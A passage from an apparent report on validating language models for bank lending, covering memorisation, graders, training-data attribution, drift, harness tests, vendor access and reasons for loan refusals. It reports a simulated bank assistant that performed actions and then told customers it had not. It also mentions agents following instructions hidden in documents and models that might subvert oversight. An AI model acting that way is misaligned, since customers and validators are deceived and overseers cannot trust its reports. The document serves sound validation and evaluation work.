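The model then forecast returns from news headlines. Its forecasts were more accurate for the companies and dates it recalled better. An increase of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. This effect disappeared after the model's training cutoff. The test needs only the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, which some vendors provide.

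A local bakery probably never made the news, so the model is unlikely to have memorized its default. But the model will have been trained on reports that restaurants closed in the spring of 2020, and could do well on applications from 2019 by using hindsight about whole industries.

Membership inference methods try to tell from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data, but they do not yet do so reliably. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) applied five such methods to seven models and 42,800 financial prompts. The raw scores seemed to identify which models had trained on data from a given date, with an AUC of up to 0.99, but they mostly reflected differences in scale between models. After correction for this, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. An earlier version of the paper reported that filtering out memorised signals improved investment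 returns, but the researchers withdrew that claim after finding errors in their test.

Other researchers try to remove the hindsight. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve models, each trained only on text from before a set year between 2013 and 2024. They can be tested on past data without hindsight, but each has 1.3 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the models a bank would want to test. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, instead adjust an ordinary model's output to reduce the influence of memorised outcomes. For one model, the average correction to simulated trading returns was −67.1%. The size of the problem evidently varies, since Roy and colleagues cite a comparison on financial news in which hindsight made only a modest difference.

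The bank can keep its most recent loans out of its fine-tuning files and use them for testing. The safest test of a pretrained model uses loans whose outcomes became known after the model's training cutoff, but few such loans exist when the model is new.

### Text that has no outcome

Validators cannot use later events to judge whether a remark such as "seasonal revenue makes repayment uncertain" was fair, so they need people or other models to grade the text, or a proxy they can measure.

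Expert credit officers are the natural graders, but they are expensive and may share the habits that the model learned from their memos. Language models can grade thousands of memos cheaply. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) lists nineteen weaknesses of such graders. These graders may favour the first of two answers, longer answers, answers with confident references, or text from their own model family. Several graders can also agree on a wrong answer because they share blind spots.

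How well language models grade conversations depends on the question they are asked. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) had two language models check what a simulated bank assistant told its customers, and graded 100 of the conversations himself without seeing the models' labels. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether the assistant had denied doing something it had done, the two models' agreement with him was 0.81 and 0.92. On the vaguer question of whether a message was otherwise misleading about the status of a request, neither model exceeded 0.09.

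Even a good grader can badly overstate a rare fault. Suppose one catches 90% of memos with an unsupported remark and wrongly flags 5% of sound memos. If 2% of memos really have the fault, the grader flags

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

and nearly three-quarters of its flags are false. A validator who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%

But if the validator thinks the false-alarm rate is 6%, the corrected figure falls to 0.8%. Experts would therefore have to grade many sound memos to estimate that rate precisely.

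Validators can test a language model on tasks set in an invented world as a proxy for real outcomes. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) generates written tasks with a known, exact probability for each answer. In one, a credit memo describes a healthcare company during an economic contraction, and the correct probability of default is 12.3%. A validator can compare the model's estimates with such figures immediately, without waiting for real outcomes. This tests how well the model handles uncertainty under the rules of the invented world, which real borrowers may not follow.

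Public benchmarks are another proxy, but a model may have seen the answers in training. Word-for-word search can check for this if the developer has published the training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that 161 of 36,934 test items shared a run of 13 words or tokens with one corpus. Removing them hardly changed the results of its comparison between two ways of selecting training data.

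*Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a probe of the model's activations for the same purpose, and notes that a word search can miss paraphrased items that still inflate scores. It also describes a statistical test that doesn't need the corpus. The order of a benchmark's questions is arbitrary, so a model that gives the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones was probably trained on the file.

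*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 models on original and paraphrased questions and found that contamination raised scores but rarely changed how the models ranked. A bank could therefore still use a contaminated benchmark to shortlist models, but not to estimate an error rate.

### Finding the training data behind a failure

Once outcomes or graders have exposed a fault, attribution may help find its source. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* is good evidence for this because the researchers had not planted the fault. The open model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before its developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Afterwards, it would comply if the request also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

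The researchers averaged the differences in activations between complying and refusing answers. They ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched this average. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Many of the pairs seemed to have the wrong answer marked as preferred, and swapping the labels reduced the behaviour by 78%. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing the data from the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84%. Ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge. Both of the more expensive methods did better when the researchers removed only a small amount of data.

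Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success removing ordinary habits. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, including using bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. They filtered out the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by methods including EK-FAC, probes and a language-model judge. For most behaviours, with refusal the main exception, this worked no better than removing random examples. Even deleting all the bold markup from the data didn't make the model use less bold. Most of the habits also appeared after training on coding problems alone, so Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mainly brings out an assistant persona that the model already had.

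The same methods worked better when the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The first row of the table is for the model trained on the full mixture. For each of the other rows, they removed 6,000 examples and retrained the model.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|---|
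| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC, the only influence function in the table, did little better than chance, while a judge that read the examples found almost all the risky ones. A bank whose loans were defaulting too often might likewise do better having a model or a credit officer read the files on similar borrowers than using an influence function. The reader would need some idea of what a bad file looks like. If the cause is a subtle pattern across thousands of reasonable memos, Rosser and Lee's main result suggests that no ranking of the memos will isolate it.

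Sometimes a model's behaviour is caused by a reward rather than a document. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and after the launch of GPT-5.1 the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It then compared answers to the same problems during reinforcement learning, and found that in 76.2% of the data sets the reward for this personality was higher for answers that mentioned the creatures. The mentions also spread to responses without the personality, probably in part because later training reused the model's own answers.

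According to OpenAI, counting words and comparing rewards were enough to find the cause, without scoring the influence of individual training examples. The investigation began after users complained, and OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it ended. A bank probably couldn't see a vendor's rewards, so it could only have counted words.

Attribution methods have not yet proved reliable for reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour by rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model for answering one nonsense word with another. Attribution seemed to identify the responsible training steps at more than four times the chance rate. But ranking the steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three training runs. Results for single responses also changed when Nautiyal generated a new sample from the same trained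 model. In all three runs, however, the gradient of the planted word pointed in the expected direction, which suggests that scoring individual words may work better than scoring whole responses.

### Watching for drift

A probe could show the bank that its applicants are changing. If the average score for seasonal trade doubled over six months, the validator would know to investigate, even if no field in the bank's database recorded seasonality. But as long as the weights and the prompt stay the same, identical applications produce essentially identical activations. If rising rents made bakeries twice as likely to default but their applications stayed the same, neither the probe's score nor any other internal signal would change.

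Concept drift is a change in the risk that the same inputs indicate. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes it as the main way credit models fail when used across economic cycles. Detecting it requires data on outcomes, or at least outside information such as rents. The model's internal signals are better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. The bank also has to rebuild these signals whenever it changes models, because a direction that represents seasonal trade in one model will generally have no meaning in another.

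A bank can compare outputs across models without any internal access. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, who work for a Spanish bank and an insurer, propose running the same prompt many times and recording the share of each answer. To measure a shift between two dates, they use the total variation distance, among other measures:

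D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answer i on the two dates. Suppose 100 runs of the bakery's application in January produce 70 approvals, 20 referrals to a senior officer and 10 refusals, and 100 runs in June produce 55, 25 and 20. The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.15. Two samples of this size from an unchanged model would differ by about 0.065 on average, so the validator should investigate.

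The researchers tried the method on a borrower who earned €60,000 a year and owed €24,000 in annual payments. Under the rules stated in the prompt, the correct classification was medium risk. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes answered high risk, and the error rate depended strongly on the wording of the question. Asking the model to review the ratio didn't solve the problem. With one wording, some responses began with "high risk" but ended with the correct answer, so that wording scored 100% if the researchers counted the final answer and less if they counted the first. A bank would have to decide which answer to count before comparing results from two months.

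Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that repeated runs cost money, can miss rare answers, and cover only the prompts someone thought to test. A shift in answers also doesn't show which version was right. For example, a model that kept recommending the same loans in a recession might be more worrying than one that changed its recommendations.

### The software around the model

Payzun and colleagues, of the consultancy Prometeia, argue that banks should validate the whole application rather than the model alone. They group the evidence for validation into five areas: data, model design, performance, use and governance, and technical implementation. They would treat a new model, prompt or search index as a controlled change, and repeat tests on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios. Their position paper draws on experience with financial institutions and reports no experiment.

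One of their suggestions is to rerun a task with one component, such as the document search, changed or switched off. This would directly answer part of the bakery question. If the remark about seasonal revenue disappears when the validator removes the old industry report, the bank has found a cause without searching 40,000 loan files.

Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, ran an experiment in a simulated retail bank with rules that paraphrase EU law on matters such as credit withdrawals, refunds and money laundering. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in each of five versions of the surrounding software, or harness, for a total of 3,120 conversations. In one version, the bank's workflow looked up the relevant facts in advance. In another, the model called tools one step at a time. The other three modified this tool loop by making the model search for the policy, adding a long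 customer history, or having a second copy of the model review each action and message. A program scored the assistant's actions and messages. The table gives the percentage of cases with neither a violation nor an unnecessary refusal.

| Model | Facts in advance | Tool loop | Policy by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
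| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| gemma-4-31b | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |

Of the four models, the Qwen model was the most compliant when it had a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy. The harness made no detectable difference for deepseek-v4.1-flash. The variation in the harness's effect between models fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so the changes in ranking are a warning rather than a firm result. Still, each model's weights and training data were the same throughout, so the bank could not have used an attribution study of that data to choose a harness.

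The reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without causing more unnecessary refusals. It didn't help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, presumably because the second copy made the same mistakes with dates as the first. Huyut recommends ordinary code for such rules.

In 26% of the 287 conversations with a violation, the assistant took an action and then told the customer it had not. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal and then explained that the deadline had passed. A validator who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. In cases where the assistant should have refused, Huyut's scripted customers pushed back as if it had, even when it had not. This may have encouraged the denials, so the share could be lower in practice.

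The models were moderate in size and ran with reasoning turned off, so stronger ones might handle the dates better. The experiment also did not cover credit decisions. A comparable test of the loan-memo system would vary how the model receives the credit policy and check each recommendation against the figures in the application.

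## Effective challenge and access to vendor models

Reviewers can properly challenge attribution evidence only if they can recompute it. Banks that hold a model's weights can usually arrange this for their own fine-tuning, but rarely for a vendor's pretraining. Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and the authority to get a model changed. All three are harder to provide when the evidence is a ranked list of loan files or a circuit inside the model.

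### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

Someone reviewing a scorecard has to understand statistics and lending. A reviewer of an attribution ranking must also know whether the scores estimate influence or support, which sign means a file encouraged the refusal, and how the software approximated the curvature. For a circuit, the reviewer needs to know how much of the graph consists of error terms and what the fixed attention patterns leave out. Many banks would have to hire outside reviewers with this knowledge. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies expect a bank that does so to oversee the reviewers' work and incorporate it into its own model risk management.

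The agencies care more about how rigorous a review is than about where the reviewers sit in the organisation, although they do mention conflicts of interest between development and validation teams. With attribution, even a reviewer from another department can depend on the developers. A reviewer who works from the developers' scores accepts their choice of method, loss function and settings, so an independent review has to start from the training files and the model weights.

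Rerunning the analysis of the bakery's refusal requires the exact version of the model, the 40,000 loan files, the fine-tuning code and the prompt. Methods that follow the training run also need saved checkpoints and the optimiser's internal state, so the bank has to decide to keep these before anyone disputes a draft. A bank can do all of this now for a model whose weights it holds. Schoenegger and Roth have released the code for their comparison of twelve attribution methods, which they ran on open-weight models. Because of the computing required, they tested models only up to 8 billion parameters and used only low-rank fine-tuning. A reviewer can also rerun circuit tracing on an open-weight model, but nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

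Varying the method and the seed is just as feasible, but the results are harder to interpret. Different types of method produce different lists, and a second autoencoder finds different features, so a reviewer who gets a new list hasn't refuted the old one. A better check is to compare what each list predicts. If the developer's list and the reviewer's list contain different files, the bank can retrain without each set and see which removal changes the recommendations.

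The bank then has to write down a threshold before the runs, because anyone who chose it after seeing the results could choose the verdict. It might accept that the flagged refusals cause the seasonal gap only if removing them narrows the gap by at least 5 points more than removing random refusals does, measured at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. In the invented retraining results, the interval ran from about 7 to 15 points, so the claim would pass with this threshold but fail with a threshold of 10.

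For a circuit, the threshold could be a minimum share of new applications for which the proposed mechanism correctly predicts the model's recommendation. It has to account for the accuracy that guessing alone would achieve. If the model recommends refusing 70% of applicants, a reviewer who always predicts refusal will be right 70% of the time, so a mechanism with 75% accuracy adds very little. The supervisors' texts set no threshold for either kind of evidence, so a developer and a reviewer could argue about what counts as failure unless the bank decides beforehand.

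Finally, the reviewer must be able to act on a failure by postponing the launch, ordering another fine-tuning run or limiting the size of loans. These remedies work for the parts of the system that the bank controls, but the bank can't order a vendor to repeat pretraining. It would have to work around a fault in pretraining or buy a different model.

### Choosing the convenient method

In their paper's ethics statement, Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick an attribution method that supports a desired claim after other methods have failed to. They compared four gradient methods and note that "influential" has several valid definitions. For example, an analyst can rank files by the absolute size of their scores, or only by how strongly they helped produce the output. With two loss functions and three limits on the number of tokens that count, the developer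 of the loan-memo model could choose from 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 possible lists for a single draft.

Suppose the developer does not want to find that the cautious officer's memos caused the refusal. Ranking by absolute size would mix memos that encouraged the refusal with approvals that discouraged it, and could push some of the officer's memos off the first page. A keyword ranking might hide them more thoroughly. Schoenegger and Roth read through examples by hand and found that keyword rankings often responded to repeated prompt templates. Loan memos share a template, so a keyword ranking could return harmless-looking files with the same layout as the bakery's.

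The chance of finding a convenient answer grows quickly with the number of attempts. Say each of four types of method has a 30% chance of leaving the officer's memos out of its top 100 even though they caused the refusal. If the methods' errors were independent, the chance that at least one would leave them out is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

and a developer who reports only that one has a clean result to show. A bank could require all four to come back clean, which would cut the chance of missing the memos to 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But if each method also has a 10% chance of accusing a harmless group of files, the bank would now investigate 34% of sound models for nothing. The errors of real methods are unlikely to be independent, so these figures exaggerate both effects.

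Even an honest developer who tries several attribution methods and stops at the first sensible-looking list of influential training examples will tend to stop at one that matches what the team already believed. Whether or not the developer intends to mislead, the bank should name the main method and its settings in advance, and the developer should report every analysis the team ran. The reviewer should also choose which applications to explain, since a developer can select cases as easily as methods. People with a stake in the result can also deliberately manipulate attribution scores, so a bank shouldn't rely on scores that only an interested party has computed.

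### Which tools run with which access

How much of this a reviewer can do depends mainly on what the vendor hands over.

| What the bank has | Attribution | Mechanistic tools | What a reviewer can rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interface only | Word search and text similarity over its own files; retraining without chosen files, if the vendor offers fine-tuning | None | Tests of the model's outputs |
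| Open weights | Any method over its own fine-tuning files | All | Everything except analysis of the pretraining data |
| Open weights and open data | The same, plus word search over the pretraining data, and influence over all of it at very high cost | All | Everything, if the budget allows |
| Vendor-run analysis | Whatever the vendor agrees to run | Whatever the vendor agrees to run | Nothing directly, but the bank can set blind tests |

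If the vendor's interface lets customers fine-tune a model on uploaded files, the bank can fine-tune it with and without one officer's memos and compare the recommendations. This test doesn't require gradients, but it does require several runs of each version, and the vendor may not let the bank control the random seed or see the fine-tuning settings. The vendor might also retire the base model before the test is finished.

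When the vendor runs the analysis, the bank can still use the test with thirty invented memos by uploading them among its own files without telling the vendor. The memos have to look ordinary, or the vendor could find them by reading the files. The bank can't run this test on the pretraining data, because it can't add memos to that data before the vendor trains the model.

### What supervisors expect for a vendor model

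In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept that parts of a vendor's product may be proprietary, and that a bank may never receive the "code, data, or methodology" it would have for its own model. They hold that the principles of model risk management still apply. Sound practice includes understanding a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and monitoring whether it stays accurate and fit for purpose. A bank that customises the model should document, justify and evaluate its changes. The guidance excludes generative AI, so a bank would apply it to a language model only by analogy.

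The agencies are asking banks to understand data that the banks may not see. For a traditional product, a bank can learn a lot from the vendor's description of the data. Suppose a vendor sells a small-business credit score and tells the bank that it fitted the score to 2 million US loans made between 2018 and 2022, counted a borrower as defaulting after 90 days without payment, and left out firms under a year old. Without seeing a single record, the bank knows that the score covers a mostly low-interest period and is uninformative about start-ups. Those three facts are so useful because the score has only a few dozen inputs and one purpose.

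A description of the same length for a language model, such as "public web pages, licensed books and code up to March 2026", would give the bank almost no information about how the model assesses a bakery that closes for the winter. So the bank can satisfy the agencies' wording with a summary and still lack the understanding that the agencies presumably wanted it to have. The customisation passage is much easier to comply with, because the bank chose the 40,000 loan files itself and can document and test that choice with every tool its access permits.

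### Public summaries and contracts

Two laws now require developers to publish some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. For text, the provider gives the total size in one of three broad bands, the widest of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. It also names the large public data sets it used and lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. California's law on training-data transparency, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary with a dozen items, including the sources or owners of the data sets, the period of collection, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

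For the bakery, the EU list might reveal that the vendor scraped a website of advice for small firms. It wouldn't show which pages the vendor kept after filtering, how often they were used in training or what they contained about seasonal trade. The vendor may also have scraped sites that aren't on the list, which omits 90% of the domains. Neither law gives anyone the training text, so neither makes attribution possible. The summaries are more useful for other parts of validation. For example, the collection period helps the bank choose old loans whose outcomes can't have been in the training data.

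The AI Act also requires providers to give companies that build on their models some documentation, including the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider curated it. A bank that fine-tunes a vendor's model in the EU could ask for this documentation. Providers of free, open-source models are mostly exempt from this requirement, but they still have to publish the summary.

Anything beyond that depends on the contract. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks' contracts for technology supporting critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. A vendor could well argue that these rights cover the service but not the training data it collected years earlier. American banks have to negotiate such rights themselves, and a small bank has little leverage over a vendor with a billion users.

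A bank might do better to ask for things the vendor can provide more easily. The most valuable is probably access to a fixed version of the model for two or three years, since the first 400 loans take over a year to mature. The bank could also ask the vendor to run an agreed attribution method on twenty questions the bank chooses and let an outside reviewer inspect the results under a confidentiality agreement. Several banks that use the same model could share a reviewer and split the cost.

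### Open models and proof of training data

A bank can avoid the negotiation by choosing a model whose developer has published the weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. A reviewer could read what the training text contains about seasonal businesses, use OLMoTrace to search it for phrases from a draft, and measure the seasonal gap at successive checkpoints to see when in training it appeared. If the gap widened sharply during one stage, the reviewer would know which part of the data to examine. These checks require no attribution method, but a reviewer can't run them on a model whose vendor publishes only the final weights.

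But fully open models tend to be less capable than the leading commercial ones. A bank might accept that for a narrow job like drafting loan memos, where fine-tuning makes up some of the difference. It still can't study OLMo and apply the findings to a commercial model, because influence scores for the same fine-tuning examples can differ greatly from one base model to another, and pretraining data differ even more.

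Publishing a data set also doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on it, and a vendor that keeps its data private might still want to prove something about it. Cryptography offers a partial answer. The vendor computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes) for every document. It then combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left, which it publishes before training. Later it can prove that a particular document was on the list by revealing that document and one hash from each level. For a collection of 3.2 billion documents, the size of OLMo 2's, the proof takes 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

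The published hash commits the vendor to a list, but it doesn't prove that the vendor trained on the whole list or on nothing else. To check that, an auditor with access to the data could rerun parts of the training from saved checkpoints and compare the resulting weights. If the vendor saved enough checkpoints to divide training into 1,000 segments and used undeclared data in ten of them, an auditor who reran 50 random segments would miss all ten about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would have to rerun roughly 260 segments, about a quarter of the training run. Small numerical differences between processors also complicate the comparison.

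A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs, so in principle the auditor would not need to see the data. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the training itself, which rules it out for a commercial language model at present. The proof would also establish only which data went in, so the bank would still need attribution, or something better, to learn how those data influenced the model. For the bank's own files, ordinary hashes are enough. If the bank records one for each of the 40,000 files, a reviewer can confirm in minutes that the developer trained on the version the credit team approved.

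### Evaluators inside the AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because information about training is commercially sensitive, so it shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand how evaluations can go wrong and to hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face about evaluations. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's Irene Solaiman said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, a condition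 that model validators would recognise.

The terms are fairly generous. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's six staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require them to remove information in a few preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it.

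OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering assessors model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire will study the models' internals to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

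These assessors work under tighter limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which requests the company declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

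Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, involving six people for four months. Under a further restriction quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Critics doubt that either arrangement amounts to a real check. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, but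 Anthropic can still withdraw that authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom supervisors station inside the largest banks, but those examiners have their access by law, and a bank can't remove them for findings it dislikes. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't make it change a model, and the power to force changes is the condition of effective challenge that matters most to a bank.

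None of the announced projects concerns lending, but Apollo plans to investigate whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert oversight, and will have access to checkpoints, training data and records of training interventions. A bank that wants to know whether rewarding firm conclusions taught a model to refuse loans to bakeries is asking the same kind of question and would need the same kind of access. If these pilots go well, banks or their supervisors could ask vendors to let an assessor investigate a few credit questions on similar terms.

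The bank would also want to hear about problems quickly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixing problems before they publish. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the fault were in how a model treats loan applicants, banks would keep using the model for weeks after the vendor knew. A contract could require the vendor to tell its bank customers as soon as it learns of a problem.

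### What AI agents add to a review

Banks that lack expert reviewers may turn to AI agents, which can read a developer's documents, run tests and draft findings. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) argues in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* that comparing agents with manual validation overstates what the agents contribute. A bank has to digitise its records and automate its standard tests before an agent can do anything, and those steps alone would find many faults. He therefore proposes comparing an agent with an automated workflow that uses no language model, and crediting the agent only with faults that the workflow missed.

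He tried out the scoring on six versions of an invented credit scorecard with five planted faults. The automated tests caught three faults and missed two. One fault they caught was a wrong weight that raised an applicant's score from 536 to 561, above the cutoff of 550. In one of the missed cases, a developer had described the scorecard's calibration as acceptable although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults against an expected 20. In the other, a developer had studied a feature based on districts without checking how it affected different groups of people, although a district, like a postcode, can stand in for race.

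Four simple scripts simulated bad reviewers. One repeated the automated tests' findings, one escalated every case, one reported harmless differences as faults, and one believed everything the developer wrote. They tied on ordinary measures, with four of six cases right and three of five faults found. Under the stricter scoring, none found anything new, but they differed in their separate counts of false alarms, needless requests and false statements accepted from developers. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a calibration check to the automated tests, the tests caught the first of the two missed faults, and the script that repeated their findings rose to four of five faults found, though the script itself was unchanged.

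No AI agent has taken this test yet, so the study doesn't show whether agents add anything. Earlier versions of the test suite passed all their own checks despite containing nine defects, including wording that hinted at the answers, which shows how easily a bank could fool itself. The script that believes the developer's claims is also a warning, because a language model that reads the developer's documents may do the same, or even follow instructions hidden in them. Ahmadi Achachlouei would never allow an agent to waive a test or approve a model.

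He also gives a formula for the hours of staff time that an agent must save on each validation to pay for itself:

hours = (set-up cost / number of validations + running cost per validation) / hourly cost of staff

If the agent costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per validation, and staff cost $150 an hour, it must save more than 34 staff hours per validation to recover its cost over 20 validations. Those savings are counted after subtracting the time people spend checking its work.

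A bank could judge attribution in the same way. Suppose a search for the word "seasonal" finds 260 of the 300 refusals that cite seasonal revenue, and an attribution ranking finds 220, including 20 that the search missed. Although the ranking found 220 files, it added only 20 to the search results, and the bank can work out what each of those 20 cost.

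## Giving reasons for a single decision

A bank that refuses a loan usually has to be ready to tell the applicant why. The most defensible way to find the reason is to change facts in the application and see whether the decision changes. Neither a list of influential training files nor the language model's own explanation of the decision can replace this test.

A validator studies how a model treats applicants in general, whereas a refused applicant wants to know about one decision. In the invented retraining results, the model refused seasonal firms about 22 percentage points more often than otherwise identical firms that stayed open all year. The validator can act on that figure, but it doesn't show that the baker's winter closure caused her refusal. She also has one late payment and only two months' running costs in cash, and the model might have refused her for either.

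### The US duty to give specific reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant the main, specific reasons for the decision or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application. A business with yearly revenue of $1 million or less has nearly the same rights as a consumer, while a larger one must ask for the reasons in writing. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't satisfy the rule by citing its internal policies or saying that the applicant's score was too low.

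The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, requires in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The bureau thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but the lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The baker's notice could therefore read just "months of trading per year", provided that this is what counted against her.

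When a language model drafts the recommendation and an officer signs it, it is harder to say whose reasons count. For a decision based on judgment, the reasons must relate to factors that the person deciding actually reviewed. An officer who studies the bakery's accounts and reaches an independent view can state that view. If the officer reads only the draft and signs it, the reasons for the decision are whatever led the model to its recommendation, and the bank needs to find out what they were.

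In CFPB (2022), the bureau applied the duty explicitly to AI, confirming that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. In a second circular, published in the Federal Register as CFPB (2024), it told lenders not to tick a reason on its sample form if that reason didn't fit the case. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars only interpreted the duty, which remains in place because the regulation and commentary make no exception for complex models.

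Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes, none to the notice. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that disadvantaged a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. If a model marks down applicants from a postcode where most business owners are Black, the unequal result alone no longer breaches Regulation B, though state law may still forbid it. The reason given on the notice may then be an applicant's first sign that her location counted.

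### The European right to an explanation

European law requires more than a list of factors. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

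The case also dealt with other people's data. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's own, so she could check the explanation. The CJEU ruled that a company that believes such material contains trade secrets or third parties' protected data must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A country can't rule out access in advance merely because a trade secret is at stake.

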